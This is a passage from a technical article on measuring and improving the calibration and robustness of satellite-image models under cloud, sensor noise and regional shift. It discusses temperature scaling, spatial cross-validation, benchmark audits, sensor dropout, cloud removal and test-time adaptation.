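$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l - y,\; 0,\; y - u)$$

For 80% intervals, the interval score is the interval's width in metres plus 10 for every metre by which the true height falls outside it. An interval of 10–20 m scores 10 for a 15 m tree and 40 for a 23 m tree. An interval of 5–25 m scores 20 for both. Like the NLL, the interval score is a proper scoring rule, and lower is better.

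The probability integral transform (PIT), which *VOLTA* lists among the tools for regression, tests the whole predicted distribution rather than one interval level. For each pixel, it is the probability the model gave to values below the true one. Over many pixels, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A pile-up at both ends means the predicted ranges are too narrow.

### Temperature scaling

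The standard repair for a miscalibrated classifier divides all its scores z by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by T = 2 changes 4 for water and 0 for land to 2 and 0, and lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. Dividing by a positive number never changes which score is highest, so every pixel keeps its label and accuracy stays the same, but only if the map shows the most probable class. If an agency marks a flood wherever the probability exceeds 0.3, a pixel at 0.25 moves to 0.37 with T = 2 and is marked as flooded, so the agency has to choose its threshold again.

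Fitting T requires labelled data that the network did not train on. The software searches for the T that gives the lowest NLL on those data, without changing the network. Guo and colleagues did this in a fraction of a second, and they note that the validation set used for tuning other settings can also be used to fit T. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 images per dataset. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the fitted T is usually above 1 because networks are often overconfident.

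Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Guo and colleagues also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its group. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than histogram binning in 12 of their 15 image tests. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the validation data and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%.

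Guo and colleagues also found a likely reason why one number can correct so much of the miscalibration. Late in training, the 110-layer network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse, so its predictions were becoming more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable. Not every newer design has this problem. *VOLTA* cites a 2021 comparison in which vision transformers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, which is a reason to measure a model's calibration before trying to correct it.

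A single T can't correct errors in opposite directions. If the pixels in the ECE example had two classes, the overconfident group would need a T of 1.34 and the underconfident group 0.90. A single T also can't adjust for conditions missing from the data used to fit it, and it barely helps under heavy cloud, as the next section shows.

A similar correction for numeric outputs multiplies every predicted σ by the same factor s. For a Gaussian output, the best s² on held-out data is the average of (error/σ)². If that average is 4, the errors are typically twice as large as the predicted σ implies, so every σ should be doubled.

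### Test pixels next to training pixels

A model that will fail in use can still get excellent results on all these tests, most often because of how the test data were chosen. If someone labels pixels in dense clusters and sets aside a random tenth for testing, most test pixels will have a training pixel nearby. Neighbouring pixels tend to look alike and have similar labels, so the model can do well by recognising places from the training data.

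Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, measured the effect for forest biomass in central Africa. Their reference data combined inventories of 11.8 million trees into about 60,000 pixels of 1 km. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on satellite, climate and terrain variables. They tested it twice, once holding out each of ten random parts of the data in turn, and once holding out each of 44 geographic clusters in turn.

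| Test | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.53 | 56.5 t/ha |
| Geographic clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 t/ha |
| Predicting the average everywhere | – | 82 t/ha |

R² is roughly the share of the variation in biomass that the model explains. When Ploton and colleagues removed all training pixels within a set distance of each test pixel, R² fell to about 0.15 at 50 km and to almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only each pixel's coordinates did about as well as the full model, so the full model had mostly been using the satellite and climate data as a proxy for location.

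Error ranges based on a random split are also too narrow for new areas. If the errors were normally distributed, 80% intervals sized for the random split's error of 56.5 t would contain only about 65% of the true values in the held-out clusters. Similarly, if a classifier always reports a confidence of 0.90 and is right for 90% of random test pixels but only 75% of pixels in a new valley, its ECE rises from zero to 0.15.

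Random and spatial splits also give very different scores outside biomass mapping. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a comparison in which R² fell from 0.46 with random splits to 0.19 with spatial splits for a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms), and from 0.62 to 0.30 for a map of leaf properties.

### When a spatial split is too strict

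Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object to treating the lower accuracy measured on held-out blocks as the true accuracy. If the training points are spread over the whole region to be mapped, most pixels lie near a training point, so predicting an entire held-out block is harder than predicting most of the map. They recommend a probability sample, in which every location in the region has a known chance of selection. Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy without any correction for similarity between neighbouring locations.

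Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the simulation behind this argument. They knew the simulated true biomass for every pixel in part of the Amazon, so they could compute the model's real error. They placed the training points in four ways, 100 times each.

When the points were spread at random over the region, a random split estimated the error well and a spatial split overestimated it. When the points were clustered, the random split underestimated the error. When all the points lay outside the region to be mapped, even the spatial split underestimated the error, because that region contained conditions absent from the training data.

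So each side of the dispute is right for a different sampling pattern. An earlier simulation study, *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), found that spatial splits gave better estimates overall than random ones, but most real datasets fall between the conditions it simulated and an evenly sampled region.

Linnenbrink and colleagues propose choosing test data to match the map. Their software measures how far the map's pixels lie from the nearest training point, then chooses test groups whose distances to the remaining training points have a similar distribution. This method estimated the error reliably for every pattern of training points except the one with all points outside the region. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped to develop the method, and the test used one region and one type of model, so the method still needs independent trials on neural networks.

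*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) takes a simpler approach, reporting both a random and a spatial result and treating them as bounds on the true performance. That is reasonable for a map of the sampled valley, but the error in a different valley could exceed both. For a flood model that will be used on new rivers, the test set and the data for fitting a temperature should both consist of whole floods on rivers outside the training data. A probability sample of the mapped region is the best test where a team has the resources to collect one, and the same sample can later be used to correct the map's area totals.

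### Wrong labels in the test set

Every test so far assumes that the reference labels are correct. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, but 5% of the test labels are wrong at random. The model and the label are both right 90.25% of the time and both wrong 0.25% of the time, so they agree only 90.5% of the time. The model then appears overconfident by 4.5 points even though it is perfectly calibrated, and temperature scaling based on these labels would make it underconfident.

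The same thing happens with heights. In the earlier lidar example, the standard deviation was 3 m for the trees and 4 m for the lidar errors, so a correct 80% interval for a tree's real height would contain only about 56% of the lidar heights.

Systematic errors that the training and test labels share instead make the model look better than it is, because it counts as correct when it repeats them. None of the tests above can detect this. Detecting it requires reference data from another source, such as a field visit or a lidar survey, though covering a small part of the test set can be enough.

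*Application of training data affects success in broad-scale local climate zone mapping* describes how label errors and similar neighbours arise in maps of urban and rural surface types. The labels come from different experts and are likely to be inconsistent. Each expert also outlines large zones, and the software draws many samples from each one, so the samples resemble one another and accuracy looks too high. A team can measure how much experts disagree by having two of them independently label the same few hundred pixels.

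### Two audits of 152 papers

Papers on geospatial foundation models rarely provide the evidence these tests require. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 for measures of calibration and found none that reported an ECE, a reliability diagram or a Brier score. The word "calibration" referred to the sensor wherever it appeared. GEO-Bench and PANGAEA, two widely used collections of test datasets, don't include calibration in their procedures either, and two benchmarks designed to test robustness measure only accuracy.

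The papers come from a collection in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026). The collection includes earlier pretrained models for satellite images, and only 46% of the papers call their own model a foundation model. It leaves out 2026 papers and general studies of uncertainty, some of which measure calibration. The finding therefore concerns the papers that introduce these models, which a user is likely to consult when choosing an encoder.

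Corley and colleagues checked whether papers at least agree on accuracy by comparing results that two or more papers gave for the same model, benchmark, measure and type of training. In the first version of their audit, they found gaps of at least ten points in 46 of 301 cases, and Lehmann and colleagues repeat the figure of 46. In the current version, they found gaps of at least ten points in 18 of 252 cases and gaps of at least five points in 47. The median gap is only 0.1 points, so most published figures agree, perhaps partly because papers copy results from one another.

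The exceptions are large enough to change which model someone would choose. On a benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, CROMA, a model for radar and optical images, scores 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Differences in image size, data preparation or output layer training could produce such a gap, and papers often omit these details.

The two audits share two authors and the same collection, so they are not independent. Language models extracted the data for the accuracy comparison, and people checked the entries where two passes disagreed and a sample of the others. Some errors may remain in the counts, but anyone can check the CROMA figures in the original papers.

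A buyer or reviewer can't infer a model's calibration from these publications and has to measure it on local test data. Corley and colleagues advise running tests at least three times where practical, with different random starting values, to see whether a difference between models exceeds normal variation. These tests require the trained model's weights, which 39% of the 152 papers did not release.

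## What cloud, sensor noise and new regions do to accuracy and confidence

Researchers measure the effect of corruption by artificially degrading test images, which leaves the correct labels unchanged. They measure the effect of distribution shift by testing models on real data from a different place, sensor or year.

### Twelve corruptions of high-resolution images

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on high-resolution optical images with twelve corruptions, each at five strengths. Cloud, haze and brightness changes imitate conditions during the overpass. Two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, missing strips and compression artefacts imitate faults in the sensor or data link. The remaining corruptions rotate, rescale or shift the image. The benchmark covers six tasks, including scene classification, segmentation and object detection. It measures robustness as the drop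 from a model's score on clean images to its average score over all twelve corruptions.

In scene classification, the drop ranged from 3.88 to 29.35 percentage points. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | How it was pretrained | Clean images | Average over corruptions | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVSA | Filling in masked images | 84.60% | 55.26% | 23.45% |
| SatMAE++ | Filling in masked images | 91.35% | 67.50% | 29.43% |
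| GeoRSCLIP (large) | Matching images to captions | 97.40% | 91.80% | 71.03% |
| VHM | Language model with image input | 80.60% | 76.72% | 59.74% |

VHM's accuracy dropped the least, but GeoRSCLIP was still 15 points more accurate on corrupted images, so a small drop alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

Li and colleagues suggest that matching images to captions teaches a model what an image shows as a whole, while filling in masked pixels makes it depend on fine detail that blur and noise destroy. The segmentation results fit this explanation, since the models pretrained on masked images lost more than most caption-trained ones. But the masked-image models started so far ahead that the best of them, Scale-MAE, still had the highest average mIoU under corruption (60.0%).

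The most harmful corruption depends on the task. Motion blur was the worst for 15 of the 16 scene classifiers, but it lowered no segmentation model's score by more than 5.5 points. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was the worst for five of the eight segmentation models and lowered RVSA's mIoU from 69.8% to 45.3%.

These results apply only to sharp optical images, so they are little help for mapping floods with radar or crops with Sentinel-2's infrared bands. The corruption strengths are also somewhat arbitrary. Cloud lowered the large GeoRSCLIP model's score by only one point, probably more because the benchmark added little cloud than because the model handles cloud well.

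In *RSPDBench*, Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) criticise REOBench for this and base their own degradations on the specifications of Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8. For example, Sentinel-2's signal must be 72 to 174 times the noise in its 10 m and 20 m bands, so they add noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 100, 33 and 20. They also change the brightness by 3%, 8% and 15%, because Sentinel-2's brightness measurements must be accurate to within 5%.

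The ranking of seven foundation models and two networks trained from scratch largely reversed between tests of lost resolution and tests of altered brightness. On images of burn scars, the model RAMEN improved when the images became coarser, while two others got worse. Several defects together lowered scores by up to 38 points more than the worst of them alone. A single robustness score averages over these differences, so buyers should test for the defects that their own images have.

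### Real changes of place, sensor and date

In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner (2026) used real data instead. For each task, they paired test data similar to the training data with test data from another source, period, place or sensor. They tested eight geospatial foundation models on eleven tasks and five types of shift, including changes of scale. The models performed about 20% worse on the shifted data, regardless of architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning. Lehmann and colleagues report the EarthShift drop as roughly 15 to 20%.

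EarthShift ranks models by their effective robustness, a term from research on everyday photographs. A model that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on shifted data too, so a raw score on shifted data mostly rewards ordinary accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore recommends that measures of robustness control for it. In that line of research, effective robustness is

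$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}})$$

where β is the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a model's accuracy on familiar data, estimated from many ordinary models. Suppose models with 90% accuracy at home typically reach 72% abroad. A model that reaches 75% then has an effective robustness of 3 points, and one that reaches 70% has −2. Doerksen and Kerner report their scores as percentages, for each model and type of shift.

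By this measure, the geospatial foundation models were about as robust as general vision models, many of which were trained on ImageNet photographs. Even networks trained only on the task's labelled data were about as robust. No model was best on all five types of shift, and among the fully fine-tuned models, each of the top three came first on one or two. In a smaller experiment, *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) tested how well models handled lower-resolution images in two tasks, and also found no consistent benefit from satellite pretraining among medium-sized networks.

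Tests on real shifts show how much worse a model may perform in new conditions, but not why. As Faruk and colleagues note of such benchmarks, two datasets from different sources can differ in land cover, season, sensor and processing all at once. Their annotators may also have drawn the labels differently, in which case part of the 20% comes from that disagreement.

Tests with synthetic corruptions can isolate the cause of a drop in performance, but robustness to them may not carry over to real shifts. In the 2020 study of photographs, methods that helped against synthetic changes brought little or no consistent improvement on real shifts. A good REOBench score is therefore evidence that a model can handle blur and noise, but only weak evidence that it will work in a new region.

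### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Neither REOBench nor EarthShift records whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues measured both for 16 frozen encoders. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photographs, and the last is the simple baseline with no learned features. For each of the four classification datasets, they trained a linear probe on clean images and tested it on images corrupted at five levels of severity.

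The synthetic clouds have soft edges and cast shadows, and cover from about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 to all of them at severity 5. Motion blur averages each pixel with its neighbours along a horizontal line 3 to 21 pixels long. The sensor noise follows a standard model of a light detector. For a pixel value x,

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta} + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

The first term simulates the random arrival of light, and its variance, x/η, grows with brightness. The second term simulates the detector's own noise, where ε is a standard normal random number. Higher severities use a smaller η and a larger σ.

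The table gives the average accuracy of all 16 encoders and the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the two pretrained groups.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE, satellite-pretrained | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
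| Motion blur, severity 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Low accuracy is expected under the heaviest cloud because hardly any ground is visible, but the models' confidence should fall too, and it barely does. Nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, so average confidence is roughly the accuracy plus the average ECE. By this estimate, confidence fell only from about 0.69 at cloud severity 3 to 0.65 at severity 5, while accuracy fell by more than half.

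The noise levels may be harsher than most users will ever see. Accuracy of 8% is close to guessing, and a satellite that met its noise specification would be unlikely to deliver images this noisy. The results for motion blur and lighter clouds are probably more relevant to everyday use, and the errors there are smaller but still considerable. Even at cloud severity 1, the satellite-pretrained encoders had an average ECE of 0.12, more than three times their ECE on clean images.

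Segmentation shows a similar problem. Lehmann and colleagues trained a small decoder on 15 of the encoders for five segmentation datasets and tested them with blur and noise. They left out synthetic cloud because one of the datasets is for mapping clouds, and adding more would have made its labels wrong. Under the strongest blur, per-pixel ECE rose to 4.75 times its clean value for satellite-pretrained encoders and 3.47 times for general ones. Under the strongest noise, it rose to 8.30 and 7.34 times its clean value, a small difference given how much the encoders within each group varied.

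### The best-calibrated encoder on clean images may be among the worst under cloud

Teams normally choose an encoder by how it ranks on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how much of that ranking is preserved. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap places, so 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means the old ranking doesn't help predict the new one.

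The encoders' accuracy rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3 had a τ of 0.39, so about 83 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order. For ECE, τ was only 0.07, or about 64 pairs, barely more than the 60 expected by chance. Clean accuracy predicted ECE under cloud somewhat better than clean ECE did (τ = 0.27), but still poorly. Sensor noise disrupted the accuracy ranking too, with a τ of 0.05 at severity 3.

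Swin-Tiny, a small general-purpose network, had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of all 16 encoders on clean images (0.064) and the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). Over the same change in conditions, the ECE of TerraMind, a model pretrained on satellite data, rose from 0.027 to 0.51.

One reason for the low τ is that the clean values are close together, from 0.020 to 0.064. Their order may be partly chance, since three of the test sets contain only about 1,000 images each. With just 16 encoders, each τ is also imprecise. But the differences under cloud are large and fairly stable, with ECE rankings at severities 3 and 5 agreeing well (0.72). A test on clear images therefore misses most of the useful information that a test on cloudy images provides.

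Shrinking the training set had a similar effect. When the probes learned from 1% of the labelled images instead of 75%, the accuracy ranking largely held (τ = 0.75), but the ECE ranking did not (τ = 0.28). Calibration was worst with the smallest training sets. Teams often choose a foundation model because they have few labels, so they have particular reason to check its calibration.

### Satellite pretraining and overconfidence

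On clean images, the satellite-pretrained encoders averaged 84.7% accuracy and the general ones 83.9%, with almost the same ECE. Under corruption, the satellite-pretrained encoders had no advantage in accuracy, which agrees with EarthShift, and they were worse calibrated in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity.

Differences in wavelength bands do not explain the gap between the two groups. The gap was slightly larger on the two datasets where every encoder received the same red, green and blue bands, with an ECE of 0.44 against 0.25 at cloud severity 3. However, the general encoders were already more accurate on clean images from those datasets (91.7% against 88.4%), so the comparison is not entirely even.

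The satellite-pretrained and general-purpose models also overlap in calibration error. At cloud severity 3, Panopticon, a satellite-pretrained model designed to accept images from any sensor, had an ECE of 0.23, slightly below the average for the general-purpose models, while Prithvi, also satellite-pretrained, had 0.59. Someone choosing between two encoders would learn more from testing both on cloudy images than from knowing how each was pretrained.

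### Why the usual repairs disappoint

Lehmann and colleagues tried three fixes on the classification datasets. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, barely changed the average ECE of the satellite-pretrained encoders at cloud severity 3 (0.400 before and 0.403 after) and raised that of the general encoders from 0.241 to 0.251.

A single temperature cannot correct a model's confidence on both clean and cloudy images. For example, suppose a ten-class model has a confidence of 0.84 on clean images and is right 84% of the time, so the best temperature is close to 1. Under cloud, its confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 34%. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence under cloud to the correct 0.34, but it would also lower the confidence on clean images from 0.84 to 0.43.

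Temperature scaling can make calibration worse. It raised Swin-Tiny's ECE at cloud severity 3 from about 0.09 to 0.16, probably because Swin-Tiny was underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature increased its confidence on all images. The same underconfidence would also explain why its ECE under cloud was so low before scaling.

Ensembles of five probes improved calibration somewhat. At cloud severity 3, they lowered ECE by about 0.04 on average for the satellite-pretrained encoders and by less than 0.01 for the general ones. The effect varied widely between encoders. At severity 5, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.18 for OLMo-Base, a satellite-pretrained encoder, but raised it by 0.03 for Prithvi.

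The five probes share the frozen encoder's errors, which limits how much averaging can help. Some of the improvement may not come from averaging, because Lehmann and colleagues trained the ensemble members with a different optimisation method from the single probes. An ensemble of separately trained encoders might do better, but training one would take far more compute, and the experiments did not include one.

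The third repair replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a distribution of functions compatible with the training data. Its predictions should become less certain where those functions disagree. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but on clean images its ECE was 0.108, three times the linear probe's 0.036. It also needed more computation to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

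The Gaussian process therefore seems to be less confident in general, which improves calibration on cloudy images and worsens it on clear ones. A higher temperature would have a similar effect, and a direct comparison would show whether the Gaussian process adds anything beyond that. It might suit a team whose images are nearly always cloudy, but for most others, poor calibration on clear images is a serious drawback.

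### Why withholding doubtful labels fails

A relief agency could accept an inaccurate model if its mistakes reliably came with low confidence, since an analyst could check those images by hand. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether they do by discarding the 10% of images with the lowest confidence. With clean images, this raised accuracy on the rest. As the corruption grew more severe, the gain shrank to zero, and for a few encoders discarding images slightly lowered accuracy.

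Part of that decline would occur even with a perfect ranking. If a model labels 34 of 100 images correctly, discarding ten wrong labels raises its accuracy only to 34 out of 90, or 38%. The excess area under the risk curve is a fairer test because it covers every level of retention. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5.

For comparison, a random ranking at accuracy *a* has an expected excess area of −*a* ln *a*, which is about 0.37 at 34% accuracy and 0.28 at 15%. The comparison is rough because the averages mix encoders and datasets with different accuracies. It suggests that confidence still separated right from wrong labels somewhat under moderate cloud, though much less well than on clean images.

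That remaining information is hard to use because an agency has to set its confidence threshold in advance, usually on clean data. A rule such as "accept any label with a confidence above 0.9" may work well on clean data, but averaged over all the corruptions, it would accept wrong labels for at least 9.9% of test images. The share was 14% for satellite-pretrained encoders and 6% for general ones. These figures count only images whose features had moved more than the median distance from their clean versions, so the full shares could be higher.

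Confidence remains useful in some settings. In *SHRUG-FM*, a system for mapping burn scars, flags based on the model's uncertainty helped to discard many poor predictions. The system also checks whether the image and its features look unfamiliar, and these checks do not depend on the softmax. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector of this kind for satellite images.

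### Features that keep their arrangement when the image degrades

Lehmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra overconfidence arises because satellite pretraining may reward features that stay the same when the image changes. A cloudy image would then produce features much like those of a clear one, so the probe would give similar scores and stay confident, even though the details it needs for the right label are missing.

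To test this, they compared each encoder's features for the clean and corrupted versions of the same images, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F}$$

X holds the features of the clean images and Y those of the corrupted images, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and close to 0 if the two arrangements have nothing in common.

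Satellite-pretrained encoders had an average CKA of about 0.82, compared with about 0.61 for general encoders. As severity rose from 1 to 5, CKA fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for the satellite group and from 0.83 to 0.40 for the general group. The probe's confidence also responded less to feature changes in the satellite group, where the rank correlation between how far an image's features moved and confidence was about −0.07, against −0.17 in the general group. Encoders with a higher CKA tended to show a larger rise in ECE. This correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median of 0.39, but only six were statistically significant, and the 15 results are not independent because they all use the same 15 encoders.

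The evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it. If the features had stayed the same, the labels would have too, and accuracy would not have collapsed. CKA can miss changes that affect the probe's labels. Suppose cloud shifts the features of every image by the same amount in the same direction. CKA subtracts the average features, which removes the shift, so it stays at 1, but the probe may now label every scene "snow" with high confidence. High CKA could therefore mean that the features hardly moved or that they all moved together, and the two would call for different remedies. CKA is also largely insensitive to directions in which the features vary little, and a probe may rely on those directions.

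Panopticon is a clear exception to the pattern. Its CKA was 0.79, but it had the smallest share of confident errors of any encoder tested, at 3%. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that its training on many sensors helped, but one encoder is not enough to confirm this. They describe their evidence as correlational, and this part of the study used only one random seed.

### Other possible causes

The two groups of encoders differ in architecture, size and training recipe as well as in their pretraining images, and any of these differences could affect calibration. Pretraining on photographs commonly includes artificial blur and colour changes, while pretraining on masked satellite images relies mostly on cropping, flipping and masking, so the general encoders may already have been trained on degraded images. A lack of cloudy images in satellite pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because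 the gap also appears under blur and noise. Separating these causes would require training the same network with the same recipe on each kind of image.

The corruptions are synthetic, and the same severity level can represent different physical damage across datasets. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted cloud opacity for each dataset and noise for each type of sensor. A blur 9 pixels long covers 90 m of ground in a Sentinel-2 image with 10 m pixels, but only a few metres in an aerial photograph. The averages in the table therefore combine results from rather different conditions.

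All the encoders were also frozen, whereas many teams fine-tune the whole network, which could change how its features respond to cloud. EarthShift found that the choice of fine-tuning method made little difference to accuracy under real shifts, so fine-tuning alone may not solve the problem, but Doerksen and Kerner did not measure confidence. For now, a team that fine-tunes its own flood model has to test this itself, by adding different levels of cloud and noise to labelled test images and comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy at each level.

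## Coping with degraded images and declining to judge unfamiliar ones

Developers can make a model cope better with cloud and noise, but some images will still be too difficult for it. The system needs a way to recognise those images and withhold an answer.

### Training on simulated damage

Corruption augmentation adds artificial cloud, noise or missing lines to the training images and keeps their labels, so the network learns to label damaged images too. In the DeepMind comparison, training with noise recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise, but it also made noisy pixels harder to detect. The benefit may be narrow, since robustness to synthetic damage in photographs has carried over poorly to real changes.

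Opaque cloud, unlike noise, hides the ground completely. Suppose 5% of the training pixels under artificial cloud are flooded and the surrounding pixels don't indicate which ones. The usual loss is lowest when the network gives every cloud-covered pixel a flood probability of 0.05, so the map labels them all dry with 0.95 confidence. That confidence is right for the training images but far too high in a valley where 40% of the land is flooded. Marking such pixels as "no data" is safer than labelling them dry or flooded.

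### Adding radar, and losing a sensor

A model that uses both radar and optical data can keep working when cloud hides the optical view. Developers can stack all the bands into one input, or train a separate model for each sensor and average the predictions. Either way, a model given a cloudy optical image will treat the cloud's brightness as if it came from the ground, so software has to detect the cloud and blank out those pixels. Any cloud it misses still reaches the model.

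Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024), in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*, measured how predictions change when a whole sensor is missing at prediction time. They used about 30,000 crop samples from around the world, about 2,600 measurements of moisture in living vegetation from the western United States, and air pollution readings from Chinese cities. One of their methods, sensor dropout, blanks out all data from randomly chosen sensors during training. The table shows how well four designs performed when every sensor was available.

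| Design | Crop type (F1) | Vegetation moisture (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked sensors | 0.648 | 0.714 |
| Stacked sensors with sensor dropout | 0.598 | 0.655 |
| One model per sensor, averaged | 0.605 | 0.313 |
| One encoder per sensor, shared output layer | 0.615 | 0.326 |

When data from a sensor was missing, the ordering largely reversed. The two designs with a separate encoder for each sensor lost the least performance, and sensor dropout made the stacked model considerably more robust. For both crops and moisture, losing optical data hurt the ordinary stacked model more than losing radar data did.

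These robustness results need care because they compare each model only with itself. The score is

$$\mathrm{PRS} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - E_{\text{missing}}/E_{\text{full}}}\right)$$

where E is the model's typical error with a sensor missing or with all sensors present. A model whose error rises from 10 to 15 scores 0.61. A model whose error stays at 20 scores a perfect 1, although it is worse in both situations. The separate moisture models explain less than half as much variation as the stacked one, so they had less accuracy to lose.

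Mena and colleagues suspect that sensor dropout reduces accuracy because little of the training uses complete data. Three sensors give seven possible combinations, only one of which includes all three. A team able to train two models could keep an ordinary stacked model for complete data and switch to a dropout model when the cloud mask removes the optical image.

Extra sensors can also make models perform worse in a new region. In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from outside Africa and tested them on Africa. On some soil tasks, models did worse there with radar and other inputs than with Sentinel-2 alone. The effect was weaker in a model that averages the features from each sensor. The extra inputs may have let the models fit the training regions too closely.

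### Cloud removal that estimates its own error

Cloud removal fills in ground hidden by clouds before mapping begins. Ebel, Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues (2023), in *UnCRtainTS*, built a network that combines radar images with three Sentinel-2 images of the same place from different dates to produce one cloud-free image. For each location, it learns how much weight to give each date. It also outputs a variance for each of the 13 bands of every pixel, and learns to predict this variance with the same kind of Gaussian loss as the tree height models.

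On a benchmark with about 50% cloud cover, the reconstructed images had an RMSE of 0.051, compared with 0.079 for using the least cloudy input. Predicting the variance raised the RMSE from 0.049 to 0.051 but improved three other measures of image quality. When Ebel and colleagues grouped pixels by predicted error, the predicted and actual errors in each group differed by an average of 0.007, about a seventh of the typical error, so a user could identify many of the poor reconstructions.

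It is dangerous for a flood model to treat reconstructed pixels as observed. Suppose a river floods under cloud, and the only clear images date from the week before. The cloud removal network may fill the gap with a sharp picture of dry fields, which the flood model will probably label dry with high confidence. The predicted variance may be too low to signal the error, because the network learned it mostly from land that had changed little between dates. Radar could reveal the water, but only if the network has learned to weight it more heavily than the clear optical images.

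A map should therefore mark which pixels are reconstructed, and a flood map should not use optical data to label a pixel unless an image taken since the flood began shows the ground there. Passing the variance on to the flood model is difficult because UnCRtainTS treats errors in different bands as independent. Haze makes these errors correlated, and flood models often rely on differences between bands. Ebel and colleagues also note that a network with plenty of labelled training data may learn to ignore cloudy dates without any cloud removal.

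### Adapting the model to each new batch of images

Test-time training adjusts a trained model to new images without using any labels. Gordon and colleagues first train an encoder to do two jobs at once, predicting the quantity of interest and reconstructing 12 kinds of data about each place, including radar, elevation, land cover and climate. These data exist for new places too, so the reconstruction error can guide an update of the encoder's parameters θ:

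$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\lambda}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\frac{\nabla_\theta R_m}{\lVert \nabla_\theta R_m \rVert}$$

Here R is the reconstruction error for data type m, M is the set of data types, and λ sets the step size. Dividing each gradient by its length gives every data type equal influence. The software makes at most five such updates on a batch of eight image tiles, predicts the quantity of interest, then resets the encoder for the next batch.

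Gordon and colleagues tested this on biomass, three soil properties and the presence of mammal species. All the models did clearly worse in Africa than elsewhere on every task except biomass. Test-time training improved the average results on all five tasks, both in Africa and elsewhere, and for most models it worked best when each batch contained neighbouring tiles.

In Africa, however, the improvement from adaptation for biomass, soil nitrogen and soil carbon shrank as values became rarer, and was about zero for the rarest. The rarest values are mostly high, and the models underestimate high values with or without adaptation. Adaptation would therefore do little to improve a carbon project's estimates for its densest forest.

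The biomass result may also overstate how well the model performs. One of the 12 kinds of data is the global canopy height map, which Lang and colleagues produced by training on GEDI measurements worldwide, and the biomass labels come from GEDI too. Some information about African forests may have reached the model through that map.

Gordon and colleagues tested adaptation on new regions but not on degraded images. Under heavy cloud, the updates might only make the encoder better at reconstructing cloud. Adaptation also makes a tile's prediction depend on the other tiles in its batch. A temperature or conformal threshold fitted to the original model may not suit the adapted one, so the calibration images would have to go through the same updates.

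### The area of applicability

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can work without the correct answer for a new image, because they measure how far the image is from the training data. Ecologists have a well-developed version of this approach for maps made from tables of variables such as temperature and rainfall. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error still holds on average.

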